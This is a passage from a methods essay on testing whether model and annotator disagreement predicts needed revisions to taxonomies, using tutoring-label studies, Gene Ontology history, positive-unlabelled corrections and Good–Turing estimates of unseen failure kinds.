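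Training annotators can hide faults in the written coding rules. Tai and Li cite an agreement score of 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance) for the original coders of the European Council statements after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published rules reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some distinctions in discussion without writing them down. A taxonomy's disagreement signal could therefore rise when new annotators join, even though neither the list of categories nor the failures have changed.

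Labelling the same cases twice shows how much disagreement comes from inconsistency alone. In a separate part of their study, Pitre and colleagues had a language model check 304 debates twice for premature consensus, using almost identical definitions. The two runs agreed on 81% of debates, with a kappa of 0.62. The same kappa between two different annotators would therefore give little reason to blame the category.

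To decide what an error calls for, Tai and Li read five to ten affected documents for each pattern of errors and assign it to one of four causes:

| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The written rule clearly supports the human label | Improve the model or its prompt |
| Faulty human label | The rule supports the model, or similar cases have different human labels | Check the labels |
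| Unclear rule | The entries are incomplete or contradict each other | Rewrite the entries and test them on new cases |
| Missing rule | The existing definition cannot settle the question | Ask subject experts to decide |

Only the last two are possible gaps in the taxonomy, and only the last might require a new concept. In the reports from Pakistan, the model found just 46% of government attacks on civilians. Human coders had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, so Tai and Li did not change the category's definition, even though the low figure looks like the result of a bad one.

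When several models disagree, rewriting a rule to improve one model's annotations could make another's worse. The new rules for political violence, developed with Llama, also helped Google's Gemma. But for the European Council statements, a rule that raised Gemma's F-measure on the category it targeted by 0.044 lowered Llama's average across all categories by 0.035.

### Disagreement before a six-month revision

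The closest thing to a backtest of disagreement comes from research on tutoring. In January 2026, two education experts wrote rules for labelling what tutors do, then revised them until July. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that six language models from different companies were later given the January rules and labelled 6,595 statements by tutors, taken from sessions the experts had not used. The models did this after the July rules were final, so their disagreement could not have influenced the revision.

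For each statement, the researchers measured how widely the models' labels were spread:

disagreement = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ 6

p is the share of models that chose a given label. The result is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. A three-to-three split gives 0.39. A label's score is the average of this result over the statements that received the label, weighted by how many models chose it for each one.

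The researchers divided the 30 labels, including "none", into three equal groups by disagreement. They then compared how well the six models applied the January and July rules to 4,032 statements that the experts had labelled. The last column divides each gain by the largest gain possible:

| Disagreement under the January rules | F-measure, January rules | F-measure, July rules | Share of possible gain |
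|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.295 | 0.429 | 19% |
| Medium | 0.546 | 0.581 | 8% |
| Low | 0.660 | 0.667 | 2% |

The revision helped most where the models had disagreed most, and the differences remain after allowing for how much room each group had to improve. This is good evidence that disagreement can show which rules need work.

The experts' answers helped improve the rules, but the models' disagreements alone did not. When a language model rewrote the rules using only the disputed statements and the models' reasons, accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.4% under the January rules. When the experts labelled 120 disputed statements and explained their choices, a model used their answers to write rules that reached 64.9%, compared with 57.8% for the July rules. The experts spent about three hours each, but they already had six months of experience with the material. The improvement suggests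 that much of the disagreement came from the rules, since the same models labelled the same test statements more accurately with better rules.

The study supports the idea that disagreement predicts useful redefinitions, though only in one project with two experts. The set of labels stayed largely fixed, and He and colleagues observed no additions, removals or restructuring, so the study provides no evidence on whether disagreement predicts new categories.

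It also measures how much the revision helped, not which entries the experts changed. A researcher could identify those entries by comparing the two saved versions of the rules. Each label has an explanation and four kinds of examples, so the researcher could count the changes in meaning for each label and check whether disagreement under the January rules predicted them. The baseline would again be category size, here the number of statements the experts had assigned to each label by January.

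## How to judge a signal about a concept nobody has named

The tutoring study could check whether the July rules worked better than the January ones. Most backtests have only the version record, which lists what the maintainers changed and when. That record doesn't show whether the changes were needed or whether categories that stayed the same should have changed.

### Needed revisions and actual revisions

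A revision is needed, in the sense that matters for a gap signal, if the list lacks a concept or draws a boundary in the wrong place for its purpose. There are four possible cases:

| | Maintainers revised | Maintainers did not revise |
|---|---|---|
| Revision needed | They closed a real gap | The gap is unnoticed, disputed or waiting for a later release |
| Revision not needed | They acted for legal, political or editorial reasons | The category works as it is |

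Readers of a version record can tell the columns apart but not the rows. Release notes help with the left-hand column if they give reasons, which they often don't. Ceusters and Smith (2006), in *A Realism-Based Approach to the Evolution of Biomedical Ontologies*, complained that maintainers tracked which entries appeared, disappeared, merged or split, but said very little about why. The paper distinguishes four reasons: the world changed, scientists' understanding of it changed, the maintainers reconsidered what was relevant, or someone made a clerical mistake.

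A backtest should distinguish changes in the world from changes in our understanding of it. If AI agents begin to fail in a new way in March, no signal based on January's failures could have detected it. If they had failed that way for years before anybody recognised it, a good signal should have risen long before the revision. Revision records can leave it unclear which kind of change occurred. *Would SNOMED CT benefit from realism-based ontology evolution?* (2007) found that the change history of SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology, only partly separates the two.

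Some revisions close a real gap, but their timing has little to do with the cases. *How the gene ontology evolves* (Leonelli, Diehl and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Gene Ontology gained about 450 terms for interactions between organisms after a group studying plant-associated microbes formed in 2004. The ontology had covered these interactions poorly before then, but the group's formation probably determined when the terms were added.

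Editorial revisions can outnumber additions. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports that the ontology gained 768 terms in three years and lost 4,173, partly because its editors wanted to simplify it and remove redundancy. These removals may be justified, but they don't show that the ontology lacked a concept. In 2022 the editors also stopped merging terms and began retiring them with a pointer to the replacement, so a backtest that counted merges would find none after that year.

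Laws and politics can also affect whether a taxonomy changes. A regulator's new definition of a "serious incident" could force an incident database to split a category that annotators had used without trouble. Political pressure can block a change, as it reportedly did with the personality disorders in DSM-5.

The right-hand column is harder because there is no decision to explain. Ceusters and Smith compare what exists and is relevant with what the maintainers believe, and find 15 possible situations for a term. In two of them, the list lacks a term it should have, because the maintainers either don't know the thing exists or know and wrongly consider it irrelevant. A gap signal could help in the first case, but it would probably do less in the second, where the maintainers have already rejected the concept.

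Only somebody with complete knowledge could sort every term this way. Ceusters and Smith therefore treat each new version as a somewhat better view of the world and use it to rescore earlier versions. In one of their examples, the maintainers correct a term and count one error removed. They later decide that the term refers to nothing and delete it, so the first correction had improved a term that should not have been there. In *Applying the Realism-Based Ontology-Versioning Method for Tracking Changes*, Seppälä, Smith and Ceusters later used the approach on a list of very general categories that other ontologies build on.

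Backtest scores are provisional for the same reason. A signal scored as a false alarm can prove correct in the next release, and maintainers can undo a revision that had counted as a success.

### How missing revisions distort a score

Suppose a signal flags 20 categories in a taxonomy, and the maintainers later revise 6 of those 20. The apparent precision is 6 ÷ 20 = 30%. If 5 more of the flagged categories needed a revision that nobody has made yet, the true precision is 11 ÷ 20 = 55%. Unneeded revisions make the apparent precision too high. If 2 of the 6 revisions were made only to match the wording of a new law, the true precision drops to 9 ÷ 20 = 45%.

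Correcting only the flagged categories makes the signal look too good, because the others can have hidden gaps as well. Suppose all the revisions were needed, the maintainers revised 2 of the 80 unflagged categories, and 10 more of the 80 needed it:

| | Counting revisions made | Counting revisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged categories | 6 of 20 (30%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Unflagged categories | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
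| Recall | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

Precision rises, but recall falls. Flagged categories were 12 times as likely as unflagged ones to be revised, according to the version record, but less than four times as likely to need revision.

Pesquita and Couto acknowledge that their scoring counts a predicted extension of the Gene Ontology as an error if it was needed but never made, which lowers precision. They considered favouring recall for this reason, but kept the F-measure because a method with high recall and low precision would give editors too many wrong suggestions.

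Researchers who predict protein functions have the same problem because their databases are incomplete. *Phylogenetic Profiling* warns that counting every prediction missing from the database as false gives biased results. *Evaluating a variety of text-mined features for automatic protein function prediction* reexamined some of its apparent errors and found published support for a few. For example, one paper linked the protein CERS2 to the production of ceramide, as the system had predicted. But the check covered only predictions for which the system had found a sentence mentioning both the protein and the function, so it doesn't show how many of the apparent errors were correct.

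### Waiting for late revisions

Some needed revisions are merely late. The Gene Ontology's curators discussed a major revision of its immune-system terms in 2005 and completed it in September 2006. Leonelli and colleagues say that even well-defined changes are slow because they involve difficult judgements.

A longer prediction window would include more of these revisions, including late additions like those to the lipid transporter branch. In Pesquita and Couto's tests, lengthening the intervals from six months to a year raised the F-measure by about 0.03 to 0.06, probably because more branches grow in a year.

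Longer windows also force researchers to discard recent flags, which nobody has followed for long enough. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, can include them. Suppose 10 of the 20 flags are two years old and 10 are one year old. Maintainers revised 4 of the 20 categories within a year of the flag. Of the 8 older ones still unrevised, they revised 2 in the second year. The share still unrevised after two years is:

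(16 ÷ 20) × (6 ÷ 8) = 0.60

The estimated chance of a revision within two years is therefore 40%, compared with 30% from dividing 6 by 20. The same calculation for unflagged categories would show whether flagged categories were more likely to be revised.

Survival analysis assumes that maintainers will treat recent flags as they treated older ones. That assumption would be wrong if they had since lost their funding or changed their review process. Survival analysis also cannot identify needed revisions that will never happen. A category that stays the same for ten years may not need revision, or its maintainers may have stopped reviewing it.

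### Treating unrevised categories as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for data in which some positive cases are labelled and no other cases are. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. In a backtest, the revised categories are the labelled positives, and the rest could be positive or negative.

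The simplest correction uses the label frequency, which is the share of needed revisions that maintainers actually made:

share needing revision = share revised ÷ label frequency

If maintainers made 6 of the 11 needed revisions among flagged categories, the label frequency there is 54.5%, and dividing the measured precision of 30% by 0.545 gives the true precision of 55%. But this calculation is circular, because a researcher would need to know about the 5 missing revisions to compute the label frequency.

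Researchers usually assume one label frequency for all positives, which Bekker and Davis call the "selected completely at random" assumption. The example with 100 categories violates this assumption, because maintainers made 6 of the 11 needed revisions among flagged categories but only 2 of the 12 among the others. The overall label frequency is 8 ÷ 23 = 35%. Using that figure for both groups would put the precision at 86% instead of the true 55%, and the share of unflagged categories needing revision at 7% instead of the true 15%.

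Real maintainers probably depart from the assumption because gaps that cause few complaints and few unmatched cases are easier to miss. Bekker and Davis describe a similar bias in data where positives that look more like negatives, such as diseases with few symptoms, are less likely to be labeled. A more flexible method lets the label frequency vary with the features of each case, but it requires some knowledge of how the labels arose. For a taxonomy, this could mean estimating how much attention the maintainers gave each branch.

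Even a single label frequency can't be calculated from the version record alone. If the maintainers revised 8 of 100 categories, perhaps only 8 needed it, or perhaps 40 did and the maintainers revised one in five of those. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), methods for estimating the label frequency add assumptions that attribute as many missing labels as possible to unlabelled positives. In a backtest, these assumptions would tend to make false alarms count as correct warnings.

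Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive a correction for the ROC area that also allows for unneeded revisions. If β is the share of revised categories that needed it, and α is the share of unrevised categories that needed it, then:

true area = (measured area − (1 − (β − α)) ÷ 2) ÷ (β − α)

The ROC area in the earlier worked example was 0.77. If every revision was needed and 10% of the unrevised category-intervals also needed one, the corrected area is 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.80. If only three quarters of the revisions were needed and the 10% stays the same, the corrected area is 0.595 ÷ 0.65 = 0.92. A researcher could therefore make the signal look better by assuming that the maintainers made more mistakes.

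The formula also assumes those mistakes are unrelated to the signal. The correction leaves a measured area of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't raise the score of a signal that measures no better than chance. But it magnifies any random error in the measured area, and that error is large when there are few revisions.

Researchers also need confirmed negatives, which are categories that someone has checked and found to need no change. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) points out that many of these methods choose their settings using known negatives, which they are supposed to do without. Version records rarely contain confirmed negatives, but expert reviewers could provide some.

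### Blind review of flagged and unflagged categories

In a blind review, experts receive a shuffled set of flagged and unflagged categories, with a sample of cases from each. They decide which categories need revision without knowing what the signal flagged or what the maintainers later changed.

To estimate recall, the experts also need to review some unflagged categories. Suppose they review all 20 flagged categories and a random 20 of the 80 unflagged ones, and find that 11 flagged and 3 unflagged categories need revision. Scaling up the 3 gives an estimate of 12 among all 80, so recall is about 11 ÷ 23 = 48%. However, the exact 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 20 runs from 3% to 38%, so recall could be anywhere from about 27% to 81%. If the experts have more time, they should spend it on unflagged categories.

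This method assumes that experts can recognise a gap, but people trained on the current taxonomy may overlook the concepts it omits. The Gene Ontology once defined the cytoskeleton as the internal framework of eukaryotic cells, the kind found in animals and plants. Leonelli and colleagues explain that this definition followed textbooks, and that biologists thought bacteria had no such structures. A reviewer who relied on it might have dismissed evidence of a bacterial cytoskeleton as a labelling mistake. Once the evidence had accumulated, the curators deleted "eukaryotic" from the definition.

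Other faults become visible only when a new case arrives. The Gene Ontology originally placed serotonin release under both hormones and neurotransmitters. Its curators noticed the error when they added a term for serotonin released during inflammation, which acts on cells other than neurons. Someone reviewing only the old branch might have found nothing wrong.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by describing the cases before they see the taxonomy, as the annotators did for Pitre and colleagues. The group should also include people from neighbouring fields. The Gene Ontology had defined the formation of gametes with animals in mind, and the conflict with botanists' usage surfaced when the ontology expanded to cover plants. But outsiders may request categories that don't serve the taxonomy's purpose, so the reviewers need a written statement of that purpose.

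Several copies of one language model may not provide enough variety. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, teams built from a single model failed to recover from mistakes more often than mixed teams did. The researchers suggest that copies coordinate easily but share blind spots.

Another problem is that experts who remember the later release may simply repeat its changes, so their review would add little to the version record. Recent categories avoid this hindsight problem because their next release has not come out.

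### Estimating how much remains unseen

Reviewers can only judge the cases they have. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses those cases to estimate how often an unseen kind will appear. It divides the number of categories seen exactly once, called singletons, by the number of cases. With 3 singletons in 200 cases:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%

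This works because, if we remove each case in turn and look for its kind among the other 199, only the 3 singletons have no match, so 1.5% of the cases would have been new. Biologists used similar reasoning to study how many animal species their samples had missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones. A failure that causes one case in 100 has a 13% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200.

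To apply this to gaps in a taxonomy, annotators have to sort unmatched cases into provisional kinds. If they put three different new failures under "other", that category has three cases, none of the failures counts as a singleton, and the estimate would fall from 1.5% to zero. Singletons in existing categories should not count as gaps, because the taxonomy already covers them.

With so few singletons, the estimate is imprecise. If samples of 200 cases contained three singletons on average, about one sample in five would contain one or none, giving an estimate of 0.5% or less. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) proposes an adjustment that moves estimates towards 50%, and further when the evidence from rare cases is less reliable. With the paper's settings, it would raise 1.5% to at most about 1.7%, so it would do little about this uncertainty.

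The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds are missing. In an example by Vipulanandan and colleagues, a language model answered the same question 15 times, and its answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once. Good–Turing estimation gives a 20% chance that the next answer has a new meaning. They set the true chance at 21% and divided it among 21 unseen meanings. The same 21% could have belonged to one common meaning that happened not to appear, in which case a maintainer would need one new category instead of perhaps 21.

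The number also depends on how finely people divide the cases. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 recordings from wearable sensors into 14 activities. Separating them by the sensor's tilt gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. As the divisions became finer, a larger share of the same data fell into states with too few examples. A taxonomy can therefore seem complete partly because its categories are broad.

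Good–Turing estimation does not account for how serious the unseen kinds are. A failure that happens once in 10,000 cases has only about a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 200, but it could be the most serious one. Pal and colleagues define a version that weights each state by its risk, but nobody can assign a realistic weight to a failure they have not imagined. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can put an upper bound on expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

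A different error arises when the mix of tasks changes between testing and real use. If coding makes up 10% of test cases but 50% of real use, each new failure in coding should count five times. If all 3 singletons came from coding, the estimate would be 3 × 5 ÷ 200 = 7.5%. Li and colleagues use this kind of weighting to test AI systems. Weighting can't account for a task that nobody tested, or for a failure that begins after the next model comes out.

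The method also misses a new concept when annotators don't recognise it and put the failure under an old heading, because the failure then never becomes a singleton. When a language model does the first round of labelling, Li and colleagues require every real failure to have some chance of a more reliable check. One version of their method brought the estimated chance of a new failure below 10% with 896 reliable labels and 8,943 coding sessions, compared with 3,045 of each when every label was reliable. But these checks catch only the language model's errors, so a concept that the checkers also fail to recognise stays hidden.

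### Revisions or usefulness as the standard

None of these corrections provides a complete answer key, so researchers have to decide what a backtest should try to predict.

The best argument for using revisions is that they are public and dated, so anyone can repeat the scoring and a researcher can't change the outcomes after seeing the signal. The people who make revisions also usually know the subject and have to work with the revised taxonomy. Judgements about whether a concept was needed lack these protections. Someone who has spent a year developing a signal will be tempted to count its false alarms as real gaps that nobody has recognised yet.

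*An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* describes CAFA2, a contest that scored predictions against experimental results added to databases after the deadline. Proteins with no experimental annotations at the start entered the test only if they later gained at least one, so a protein that nobody had investigated didn't count against a prediction. A taxonomy backtest could similarly include only the branches that maintainers say they reviewed, which would remove some misleading negatives.

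Missing revisions also matter less when researchers compare signals. Under the assumptions of Jain and colleagues, the same correction applies to every signal scored on the same revisions. The signal with the highest measured ROC area would then also have the highest true ROC area, even if nobody knew how many revisions were missing. This no longer holds if maintainers mainly notice gaps that one of the signals detects.

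In this backtest, a signal succeeds if it ranks the categories that maintainers later revise above the others, and does so better than rankings by category size and by recent change. Revisions with a documented legal or editorial cause should not count, as long as the researcher sets this rule before looking at the signal.

The opposing view is that people maintain a taxonomy to predict a model's behaviour, detect its failures or repair them, so a signal should be judged by whether the concept it points to helps with these tasks. A concept that helps is worth finding even if the maintainers never adopt it. If the concept doesn't help, a signal that predicted its addition has only forecast the maintainers' behaviour. Testing whether a concept helps can also start at once, whereas a revision may take years.

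Peng and colleagues similarly value a concept discovered by a sparse autoencoder for explaining an outcome, whether or not it is new to anybody's list. For example, a researcher might already know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on a headline. Li and colleagues also allow a practical definition of novelty, in which a failure can count as unseen if the fixes for earlier failures would not prevent it. Ceusters and Smith, who want classifications to mirror reality, also accept performance as evidence. If software works better after a new version of a classification adds something, they consider it more likely that the thing exists.

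A usefulness test needs a control because extra categories can help for reasons unrelated to the signal. Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 failures with the old list. Adding five concepts drawn from cases the signal flagged raises this to 70, but adding five drawn from randomly chosen cases raises it to 67. Only 3 of the 10 additional catches can be attributed to the signal. SAE Boost, which trains new latents on a dictionary's residual, needs the same kind of control.

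The signal can also locate a gap correctly while the concept proposed to fill it is wrong, because the person who reads the flagged cases may misjudge what they have in common. Several people should therefore propose concepts independently for both the flagged and the random cases.

Peng and colleagues discuss an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which detectors built on sparse autoencoders did no better than those built on the model's original activations. A concept may therefore be worth adding to a taxonomy even if the tool that found it detects it poorly. Researchers should use the same kind of detector for every concept they compare.

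Usefulness also has a weakness as a test, because it depends on the task. A concept that helps engineers repair coding agents may be useless for reporting privacy incidents. If the task isn't chosen in advance, a researcher could keep trying new tasks until the concept helped with one.

By this standard, a signal succeeds if concepts drawn from flagged cases improve a preselected task on new data more than concepts from the control cases do. The two standards agree when maintainers add a useful concept, and disagree in two of the other cases:

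| After the signal flags a gap | Judged by revisions | Judged by usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers add a concept that improves the task | Success | Success |
| Maintainers add a concept that does not improve it | Success | Failure |
| Maintainers add nothing, but the concept improves the task in a test | Failure | Success |
| Maintainers add nothing, and the concept does not improve the task | Failure | Failure |

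Harm to animals, which still has no category in the MIT AI Risk Repository, could belong in the third row. Researchers could test this by giving one group of annotators the current list and another group a list with an animal category, then comparing how many of the relevant risks each group finds.
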